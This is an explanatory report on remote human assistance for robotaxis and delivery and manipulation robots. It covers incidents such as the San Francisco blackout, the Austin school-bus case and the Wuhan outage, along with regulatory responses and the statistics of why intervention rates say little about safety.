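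Transmission is a small part of the wait for advice, which also includes any time in a queue and the time a person needs to understand the scene and enter a reply. Round-trip transmission takes about half a second for a Waymo request handled in the Philippines, compared with 0.3 seconds for one handled in the United States, while a person may need several seconds to understand the scene. Moving an assistant closer to the car would therefore save much less time than a clearer display or a shorter queue.

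Delay matters much more if the human is driving. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, and the operator's correction takes more time to reach it. Tesla says it checks the connection quality before accepting commands, but it gave Markey no delay figures, which would be more informative for Tesla than for any other company.

Of the seven letters, only Waymo's gives the full time it takes to get an answer, a "matter of seconds", and some waits could be much longer than the average. Cruise's three seconds was probably the time until someone picked up a request, since some sessions took much longer to resolve.

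### Delivery robots

Companies that run pavement delivery robots publish more impressive percentages than taxi companies do, but the percentages measure different things. Sherwood News reports Serve Robotics' estimate that its robots can navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously, with remote supervisors available for blocked paths and construction zones. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI*, a supplier's page, credits Serve with over 100,000 deliveries and a 99.8% completion rate. A delivery counts as complete even if a person steered the robot part of the way, so the completion rate doesn't show how much help the robots needed. BTW Media notes that figures for downtime, incident rates and the actual cost per delivery are also missing.

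Serve's rival Coco Robotics relies more openly on human control. Sherwood News describes operators piloting its robots with Xbox controllers. In Sacra's interview *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, the business case is that interventions are rare enough for one operator to oversee ten or more robots safely. The two accounts may describe the company at different stages, and the figure of ten robots per operator looks more like a requirement of the business model than a measured result.

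*One Operator Manages Many Robots*, a summary by the same research firm, Sacra, adds that Coco can hand over control in under 300 milliseconds. That figure doesn't include the time the operator needs to notice the request and work out where the robot is. According to the summary, Starship, another delivery company, claims its robots run autonomously more than 99% of the time, and Serve aims to have humans drive less than 5% of its miles.

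### Packing orders and folding laundry

Among deployed robots, those run by learned manipulation policies are most like the cup-placing arm in the earlier sections. Physical Intelligence (2026), which develops π0 and π0.5, published accounts by two partners that use its newer π0.6 model for paying customers. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and Weave's fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Both partners have remote staff who step in when a robot gets into trouble.

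One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, according to the caption of a promotional video. If the other 3.6% was time under human control, that is about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives Ultra's output as 165 items an hour, which would mean about 0.8 seconds of human control per item packed. The labour cost would be very small, but the autonomy figure covers only one shift, and the output figure may come from other runs.

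RoboHorizon reports that Weave's robot ran autonomously 92% of the time. Sacra's *Hidden Labor Costs at Weave Robotics* reports that remote specialists step in for five to ten seconds when a robot gets stuck. If both figures describe the same operation, specialists control the robot for 288 seconds an hour and step in 29 to 58 times. Weave says that adding its data to the model's initial training halved the number of interventions per load of laundry and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%.

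The share of time that a company claims its robots work autonomously implies a limit on how many robots one person could support. If each robot needs a human for a share s of the time, the limit is 1/s, which is another form of the fan-out formula.

| Robots | Claimed share without human help | Most robots one person could support | Robots per person reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise taxis, 2023 | 96–98% of time | 25–50 | 15–20 |
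| Starship delivery robots | Over 99% of time | 100 or more | – |
| Serve delivery robots (goal) | Over 95% of miles | About 20 | – |
| Ultra packing robot, one shift | 96.4% | 28 | – |
| Weave laundry robot | 92% of time | 12 | – |

In practice, the numbers must be lower because requests overlap. Serve's limit is also lower if robots move more slowly under human control, since its goal is in miles rather than hours.

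Very short interventions make the limit of 12 robots per specialist harder to reach. If a Weave specialist needed three extra seconds to understand each scene before a five- to ten-second fix, the maximum would fall to between seven and nine. The specialist would also switch robots every 8 to 13 seconds all day. Sacra says Weave's labour costs depend directly on how often people have to step in, and that companies which rely too heavily on humans can end up with one operator per robot.

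Neither partner explains how its staff find out that a robot needs help. The robot might call them, as an AutoIntervene arm does, or somebody might watch the video and step in, as in Sirius. If people are watching the video, the 92% and 96.4% figures leave out most of the time they spend.

None of the companies in this section is publicly known to use a calibrated alarm. The seven letters refer to "ambiguous", "unusual" or "novel" situations, but none describes a failure score with a threshold set to a chosen error rate. Physical Intelligence and its partners don't mention one either. A company may use such a threshold without disclosing it, but the calibrated monitors described in earlier sections all come from simulations and research trials. As a result, nobody outside these companies can compare the 5% false-alarm level common in that research with the rate in a working fleet.

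## Incident reports: when a stop or a request for help added to the danger

During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo cars waited at darkened traffic lights for answers from remote assistants, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Three weeks later in Austin, a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove past it after an assistant gave it a wrong answer. Such reports show that a stop or a request for help can create a new hazard, but not how often this happens or how many crashes the same precautions prevented.

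### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars wait for the answer to these requests, unlike those described earlier, which a car often resolves itself before an assistant replies.

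The filing gives this timeline:

- At noon, the first signals failed. For several hours, the cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed down.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

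Waymo doesn't explain why the surge began five hours after the first signals failed. Nightfall may have contributed, since the sun set just before 5 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, totaling at least 53 hours. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted stops as cars.

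Most crossings involved no long stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at one of those signals, at most about 23% of crossings would have involved one. The true share was lower, because the count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. Waymo also notes that, without manually reviewing each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed the help it received.

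But a few badly placed cars obstructed emergency services. Besides the delayed ambulance, SFCTA lists two fires where Waymo cars blocked firefighters, including the substation fire. First responders had to move at least two cars themselves, and in one case Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, adds that 911 calls rose by 40% that day. Dispatchers phoned Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. None of these accounts mentions a patient who got worse or a fire that spread because of the delays.

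### From a cautious request to a blocked street

Asking for confirmation made sense for a single car, because a dark traffic signal is unusual, an assistant can check it in a few seconds, and a mistake at a junction can kill someone. Waymo introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

In this blackout, one cause led many cars to request help at once. Assistants couldn't keep up, so a backlog grew, as in the earlier example of low sun confusing 100 robots. The waiting cars held up traffic at junctions without working signals.

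The jam also made the stopped cars harder to clear. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free them in a particular order. A queue that treats each car separately doesn't account for that order. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also suspects that companies are generally bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to answer, though he was speculating about this case. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, who had the most urgent need to get cars moved.

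Smith questions whether such a car has reached a minimal risk condition. Under SAE J3016, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach that condition without a human. He argues that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, might belong in level 3, which relies on a human to take over. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition, since a company can otherwise describe almost any halt as a safe stop.

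Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer whose work with Widen on hard safety constraints appeared earlier, blamed Waymo's management rather than the cars' software. He told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

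The timeline partly supports him. Waymo knew about the outage by mid-afternoon, when its own facilities lost power, but didn't suspend service until almost an hour after the surge began. GSMinfo reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, struggled to reach the company before asking it to suspend service. But the cars had kept working for most of the afternoon, so there was no obvious moment to stop until about 5 p.m. Suspending service also doesn't clear the streets immediately, because each car still has to find a parking place or cross more dark junctions on the way back.

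Waymo has since changed its cars and its procedures. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Because the alert counts requests across the fleet, it can reveal a shared cause, which a monitor on one robot can't do. At the hearing, Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most important problems first.

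Fewer requests also mean that people double-check fewer of the cars' decisions at junctions. Whether this makes crossings riskier depends on how often assistants told a car to wait on 20 December, which neither the filing nor the company's public explanation includes. If they nearly always told the car to go, the confirmations mostly added delay. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars there are per remote operator or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

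### Other fleets and other causes

In Wuhan, a fault apparently stopped many cars directly, without a queue of requests for help. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars standing in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected, out of a local fleet of more than 1,000.

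Some passengers waited for hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, though no injuries were reported. In a preliminary account, police blamed a system failure, and a summary accompanying Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) suggests that the failure triggered safety stops. If so, each car may have responded as designed, but stopping in the fast lane of an expressway is dangerous. More remote assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they might not have helped cars in Wuhan that couldn't move.

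Waymo's new blackout procedures don't cover every shared cause either. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some of the company's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. A car with a flat battery can't drive to the kerb even if an assistant answers at once, so the company has to act earlier, by keeping enough charge in reserve for a long traffic jam or by withdrawing cars before the streets fill up.

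Flooding caused another suspension on 18 November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there after cars blocked flooded junctions. Six months earlier, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. Stopping in front of deep water is better than driving into it, but a car that stops in a junction can still block a fire engine. Sending cars around flooded streets would avoid both problems if the company learned about the flooding in time.

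### A wrong answer at a school bus

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, has published a preliminary account of the Austin case. On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus.

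The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed the bus before the assistant answered "No". According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed it, and nobody crashed.

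Here the car was right to stop, but the human assistant's answer reversed that decision, although Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether the images were out of date. Neither answer is in the preliminary account. The assistant was in Michigan, which makes a missing US licence less likely, because Waymo says only its overseas staff can work with just a local licence.

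A more basic weakness may be that the car needed the information it was requesting in order to reject a wrong answer. A vehicle can refuse a suggested path that runs into a wall because its sensors detect the wall. But if it can't tell whether a bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting a confident "No".

A wrong "No" is also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car towards a child crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" usually just makes the car wait briefly. A company could therefore accept any "Yes" immediately and require two assistants to agree on a "No". If each wrongly answered "No" once in 200 cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 40,000. The improvement would be smaller in practice because both assistants would be watching the same video, which may be unclear. A second check would also add to the operators'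 workload.

Remote assistance probably doesn't explain every such violation. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had already identified a software defect that could make Waymo cars pass school buses after slowing or stopping. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over the defect in December 2025, having installed the new software by November. The Austin case came two months after that.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. Waymo says it has improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet said what caused the later incidents,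 so the share that involved a wrong remote answer is unknown.

*NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Audacy, 2026) reports that the Safety Board is also examining another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. The sequence of events in the January case is well documented, but as of September 2026 the Board had not determined a probable cause, and the reason for the assistant's mistake remains unclear. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

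### Moving after a crash

The cars that stayed in the road during the blackout should have left it, but the Cruise robotaxi that crashed in San Francisco in October 2023 should have stayed where it was. After hitting a pedestrian and stopping, it pulled over and dragged the person underneath it. Koopman and Widen used the crash to argue for hard safety constraints.

Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition because it takes the vehicle out of traffic. Cruise's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which triggered the usual manoeuvre of pulling over. Regulators then withdrew the company's permit, and LexisNexis links the crash to Cruise's eventual closure.

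In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked, hit a child and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The child had minor injuries. NTSB reports that a remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived.

The stationary car may have held up traffic, but a human could check the scene before the car moved again. This case was easier than Cruise's because the child got up and walked to the kerb. To rule out what happened in San Francisco, the assistant in Santa Monica would have needed a view underneath the car. Requiring permission to move still makes more sense after a collision than at a dark traffic light, because moving could injure someone and collisions rarely produce many requests at once.

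### Who appears in the records and who doesn't

Incident reports contain a far higher share of harmful stops than a random sample of stops would. When a stopped car blocks an ambulance, there are witnesses, phone calls and a public hearing. If a car stops for no good reason on an empty street, probably nobody reports it. A stop that prevents a crash may also go unreported, because it can look just as unnecessary.

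Overall crash figures don't show how many crashes were prevented by stops or requests for help. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that Waymo cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers. That difference also reflects other factors, such as the cars' speed, their sensors and the roads they use. It also leaves out ambulance delays in which nothing collided.

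In the same article, TechCrunch used workplace-safety records to identify dozens of injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. These records show that an unnecessary stop can directly hurt the person inside the vehicle. They cover test drivers rather than passengers, and they don't include the number of miles driven or sudden stops, so they don't give an injury rate.

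Failures to stop can be dangerous too. In 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. One also tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was deliberately slowing traffic, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Whether someone wants cars to stop and ask for help more or less often might depend on whether they studied only the freeway incidents or only the blackout.

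Calling a human would be a poor remedy at freeway speed. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins points out that delay becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. Cruise said its staff answered nearly all requests for help within three seconds, but a car at 70 mph travels about 94 metres in that time, so it has to slow down or leave the freeway without waiting for an answer.

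All of these cases involve road vehicles. Factory and household robots could fail in similar ways, for example by stopping in a fire exit. But no comparable official investigation of a learned robot's alarm or stop seems to be public, so concern about these robots rests on engineering judgment.

### What regulators changed

California took its strongest measure over cars that didn't stop. In November 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling the company's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) reports that the ban followed an incident in which three cars entered a construction closure on US 101. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and issued another recall. Neither the ban nor the withdrawal affects its service on ordinary streets, where the blackout jams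 occurred.

California's AB 1777, which took effect in July 2026, covers how driverless cars and first responders interact. It includes rules on emergency geofences, which are areas that officials can tell the cars to leave or avoid, and on communication with emergency services. A geofence could keep more cars from entering a blackout area, but a car already stuck at a junction may still need help to leave. After the blackout, the Department of Motor Vehicles told CBT News that it was developing safety and accountability rules for remote fleet operators.

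Texas tightened its robotaxi rules in 2026 after the cars blocked first responders there. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists the changes as licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. At least some of the rules were in force by May, when fleet sizes became public under them. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) reports that Tesla had 59 robotaxis in the state. Fleet size is the upper limit on how many of a company's cars could stop at once, but emergency planners also need to know how quickly the company can move them.

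Miller (2026) reports in *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, an article for investors, that China stopped issuing new autonomous driving permits nationwide on 29 April, after the Wuhan failure. This would prevent fleets from growing but wouldn't by itself change where existing cars stop when a shared system fails. An official notice would be better evidence of the suspension and of whether it is still in force.

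Senator Edward J. Markey's office says the United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls, but a recall is better suited to fixing a fault in the cars' software than a shortage of people to answer requests for help.

California requires Waymo to report stops of two minutes or more during which a car can't proceed without outside help, but Hatlestad notes that the company's public reports redact the length of these stops and the locations of stops away from the kerb. Waymo released the total for the blackout voluntarily and said that this didn't waive its claim to keep other stoppage data confidential. Lurie has asked the state for more transparency and wants companies to prove that their cars can cope with emergencies before deploying them.

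## Statistical inference: what a fleet's intervention rate can prove about safety

A fleet's intervention rate proves very little about safety, because it leaves out the failures that raise no alarm. Two fleets can both intervene in about 5% of episodes while one misses 40 times as many failures as the other. Telling them apart requires checking episodes in which nothing seemed wrong, or counting injuries and damage per mile or episode. In 2026, California stopped requiring developers of driverless cars to report how often test drivers took over, because it considered the numbers a poor guide to safety.

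### Two fleets with the same intervention rate

Suppose that every alarm leads to an intervention and that nobody intervenes otherwise. The intervention rate r (a letter that earlier stood for the rescue rate) is then the sum of the false alarms and the detected failures:

r = (1 − p) × f + p × d

Missed failures make up a share p × (1 − d) of all episodes. Many combinations of p, f and d give the same r but can have very different numbers of misses. The table compares two invented fleets over 10,000 episodes each.

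| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure prevalence p | 1% | 8% |
| False-alarm rate f | 4.2% | 1% |
| Detection rate d | 90% | 50% |
| False alarms | 416 | 92 |
| Detected failures | 90 | 400 |
| All interventions | 506 | 492 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 400 |

Fleet B even looks slightly better to its operators, because it calls them a little less often and 81% of its alarms are true, compared with 18% of fleet A's.

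An intervention rate of 5% leaves 95% of episodes without an alarm, and any number of those could be failures. Engineers can narrow that range if they know the failure rate p, perhaps from trials before they installed the monitor. Fleet B fails in 8% of episodes and intervenes in 4.9%, so it must miss failures in at least 3.1% of episodes, even if all its alarms are true. Fleet A intervenes more often than it fails, so the same calculation gives no minimum above zero.

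A falling intervention rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose fleet A raises its alarm threshold, which cuts the false-alarm rate to 2% and the detection rate to 60%. Missed failures rise from 10 to 40, but interventions fall from 506 to 258, which a company could present as progress.

### Why a limit on false alarms doesn't help

Both fleets meet the usual 5% false-alarm level, fleet B by a wider margin. Both monitors would therefore pass conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from held-out successful episodes.

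Combining the 5% limit with the intervention rate adds almost nothing. If r is exactly 5% and f is at most 5%, then

p × d = r − (1 − p) × f ≥ 0.05 − 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.05 × p

so d is at least 5%, which even the random alarm described earlier would achieve. The calculation also puts no limit on p.

More successful calibration episodes wouldn't help either, because they contain no examples of how the monitor scores a failure.

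### A limit on misses requires failures

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, set the threshold from unsafe examples instead. Their method uses a model to predict what will happen next and scores that prediction for safety, for example by the distance to the nearest car. A low score means danger.

Suppose engineers have recorded 30 cup placements that failed with nobody intervening, and noted the lowest safety score in each. They set the alarm to sound whenever the score in a new episode drops to the highest of those 30 values or below. If the new episode is going to fail, and resembles the earlier failures, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. The alarm misses the failure only if that score ranks highest, which has a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%.

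For a general limit ε on the miss rate, the method needs more than 1/ε − 1 failures. That is more than 19 failures for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the monitor can meet the limit only by raising many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that with T failures, no rule based only on the ranking of scores can have a false-alarm rate below

1 − (T + 1) × ε

With nine failures and a 5% limit on misses, at least half of all good episodes would trigger an alarm.

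The researchers tested the method on recorded drives with roughly 50 to 70 unsafe examples. The miss rate was within one or two percentage points of its target, and on drives from Boston and Singapore the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. Predicting failed grasps of synthetic objects was harder. The false-alarm rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss rate. When the researchers replaced the safety score with random numbers, the miss rate still stayed within its limit, but the alarm sounded for at least 90% of the good grasps.

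A monitor can keep missed failures within a company's limit and still raise too many false alarms to be worth acting on. In the earlier OpenVLA-OFT example, stopping and resetting broke even at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, far below the 11% in the grasping test.

The limit doesn't depend on how common failures are, because the threshold is set using only failed episodes. It would still hold if p fell from 8% to 1%, provided that the remaining failures were of the same kind. But like the false-alarm guarantee, it is an average over possible calibration sets. To show with 95% confidence that a particular monitor misses at most 5% of failures, it would have to catch 59 out of 59 failures in a separate test, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If it caught 30 out of 30, its miss rate could still be as high as 9.5% with the same confidence.

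These numbers are manageable for ordinary failures. The 100 robot arms in the earlier example run 3,000 episodes an hour, so at a failure rate of 1% they would produce 30 failures an hour, if somebody let the failures happen and labelled them. But if one episode in a million injured someone, the fleet would need 10,000 hours to collect 30 examples, and 30 people would have been hurt. Engineers can stage or simulate dangerous failures, but the guarantee then covers real ones only if the monitor responds to both in the same way.

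### Why fleet records are hard to interpret

Luo and colleagues define an unsafe situation as one that would turn out badly without corrective action. A working fleet takes corrective action whenever an alarm sounds, so its log contains few clear examples of failures the monitor detected. Most failures that run to completion are ones it missed. Calibrating a new threshold only on these missed failures would tune it to the ones that are hardest to detect and probably cause many extra false alarms.

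Software changes also limit how much past data a company can use. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. The construction-zone incident that led to California's freeway ban occurred on 5 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* notes that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. Pooling freeway miles from before and after the changes would give a longer record, but it would mix data from different versions of the software.

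A change of route can have the same effect, and an average can hide it. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites an analysis of federal data that found Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling in the same year that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed the ban. The two facts are compatible. Suppose a fleet drives 5% of its miles on freeways and has the same crash rate there as on ordinary streets. If the freeway rate then doubles and the street rate falls by 10%, the overall rate still falls by 4.5%.

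When failures are related, a record is less informative than its length suggests. A rough correction is to divide the number of episodes by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is the number of episodes in each group that shares conditions and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For groups of 100 episodes with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 1,000 episodes provide about as much information as 92 independent ones.

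Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet than for an individual driver. A driver will rarely face two collisions, so it hardly matters whether misses cluster, but a fleet could have many misses at once. The miss rate varied little over 100 random splits of their data, and they conclude that users need not worry much as long as the situations themselves aren't strongly correlated. But they took only one vehicle's path from each scene and shuffled the scenes, which would break up any cluster of related misses. The test therefore provides little evidence about what would happen during a blackout or after a bad software update.

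### California's disengagement reports

The longest public record of intervention rates comes from California. From 2014, companies testing automated vehicles there had to report each year how far they drove and how often the automated system "disengaged", usually because a safety driver took control. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which covers the year to November 2025, warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

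The formula for r applies here too, with the test driver as the monitor. A cautious driver who takes over early causes many needless disengagements, while an inattentive one causes few but misses more real problems. A company could therefore improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the tests more dangerous. Testing on quiet roads also reduces the number of disengagements.

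Even official descriptions of what counts as a disengagement differ. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines the term to cover detected failures of the technology and cases where safety requires the driver to take over. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes a broader duty to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies with identical cars could report very different totals if they followed different descriptions.

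The reports also left out much of the driving that affected the public, because companies didn't have to report disengagements under deployment permits, which allow commercial service. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between 2023 and September 2025. All companies together logged about nine million test miles in the last reporting year, nearly half of them without a driver.

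The DMV abolished the requirement in rules adopted on 28 April 2026, saying that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It did so partly at the request of companies and others, who argued that reporting routine deactivations was burdensome. The industry has an interest in which statistics replaced the old ones, though the criticism of the reports may still be right.

Companies now have to report:

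- failures of the automated system in which a test driver has to take over;
- immobilizations, in which a driverless vehicle stops in a travel lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it;
- hard braking during tests, meaning a loss of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) at a deceleration above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more;
- crashes and total miles, for both testing and commercial service.

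Hard braking is easier to count consistently than disengagements because a sensor can measure it and nobody has to judge whether it was necessary. But the count still includes both braking for real hazards, such as a child, and braking for false alarms, such as a shadow.

The definition of immobilization seems to exclude many long stops. Of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the December 2025 blackout, only the 60 or so that ended with people retrieving the car would clearly count. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for remote advice, then drives itself away, apparently would not. For stops that count, companies must report how long the stop lasted, whether the vehicle blocked emergency services, and whether several of their vehicles stopped at once. Reports of simultaneous stops could reveal a shared cause, which a yearly total would not show.

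California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that some of the rules took effect immediately and others would follow over several months. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reports that a union has since challenged part of the package in court. The lawsuit concerns permits for heavy driverless trucks, so it doesn't seem aimed at restoring the disengagement reports.

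### What a clean record can show

The calculation used earlier for AutoIntervene's ten normal runs works for any clean record. After n independent episodes without a certain kind of failure, the 95% upper limit x on the failure rate comes from

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, x is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean episodes give an upper limit of about 3%, and a thousand give 0.3%.

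The same rule works for miles. In its letter to Senator Markey, Nuro reports 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. If the miles were comparable and the incidents independent, the true rate could still be as high as one at-fault incident every 570,000 miles. The result also depends on how Nuro decides who was at fault.

When a few events have occurred, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the limit. For k events, it is the expected number μ at which seeing k or fewer would have a 5% chance:

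e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μᵏ/k!) = 0.05

| Events observed | 95% upper limit on the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17.0 |

Dividing the limit by the number of miles or episodes gives the highest plausible rate. For example, two injuries in a million episodes are compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 per million.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars had a lower death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If two deaths occurred, the requirement would rise to about 578 million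 miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, a distance over which nearly 100 people would die at the human rate.

Fleets have since grown, and at the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months. Keeping the software and routes the same for that long is now harder than driving the miles. A software version that ran for eight weeks would cover 32 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper limit on its death rate would be 9.4 per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the human rate. Companies can combine miles from different versions if they have good reason to think that each version is at least as safe as the last, but the construction-zone incidents show that an update may not fix the problem it was meant to fix.

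### Counting harm

Less severe harms are more frequent, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers in the same areas. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 such crashes over that distance and Waymo had four. The Poisson upper limit for four events is 9.2, so the reduction would be at least 77% if the 40 were correct. Such a result would be far better evidence of safety than any rate of requests for help. The main uncertainty would be the human crash rate, which depends on matching the roads and on how many crashes people fail to report.

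Crash counts need to be compared with miles driven. *California to Waymo* (2026), an article in the truckers' trade outlet Land Line, reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes in California by 19 November. That is 94% of the crashes, but if Waymo also drove 94% of the miles, its crash rate was average. In Los Angeles, the number of accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road.

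Harm counts are also slow to reveal a new danger. Waymo says the recent incidents in construction zones on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so a harm count would not have included them. The DMV banned the cars from freeways anyway, because they had repeatedly driven into areas where people were working. Regulators therefore also need rates of specific dangerous events, such as closed-lane entries per construction zone passed.

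### Auditing the episodes without alarms

An audit measures missed failures directly. Reviewers take a random sample of episodes that had no alarm and check each one for a failure. If they find none in 1,000, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of such episodes that failed.

Reviewing episodes without an alarm would quickly distinguish the two fleets. In 1,000 such episodes from each fleet, reviewers would expect to find about one failure in fleet A and 42 in fleet B. A sample of 100 from fleet B would have a 99% chance of including at least one missed failure. Watching 1,000 two-minute recordings at normal speed takes 33 hours, less than one person's working week.

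The audit gives less information about a monitor's detection rate on a good policy. Suppose the monitor catches a failure in 0.9% of fleet A's episodes. An audit of 1,000 episodes that found no missed failures would then show only that the detection rate is at least 76%. Showing that it is at least 95% would take about 6,000 episodes without a miss.

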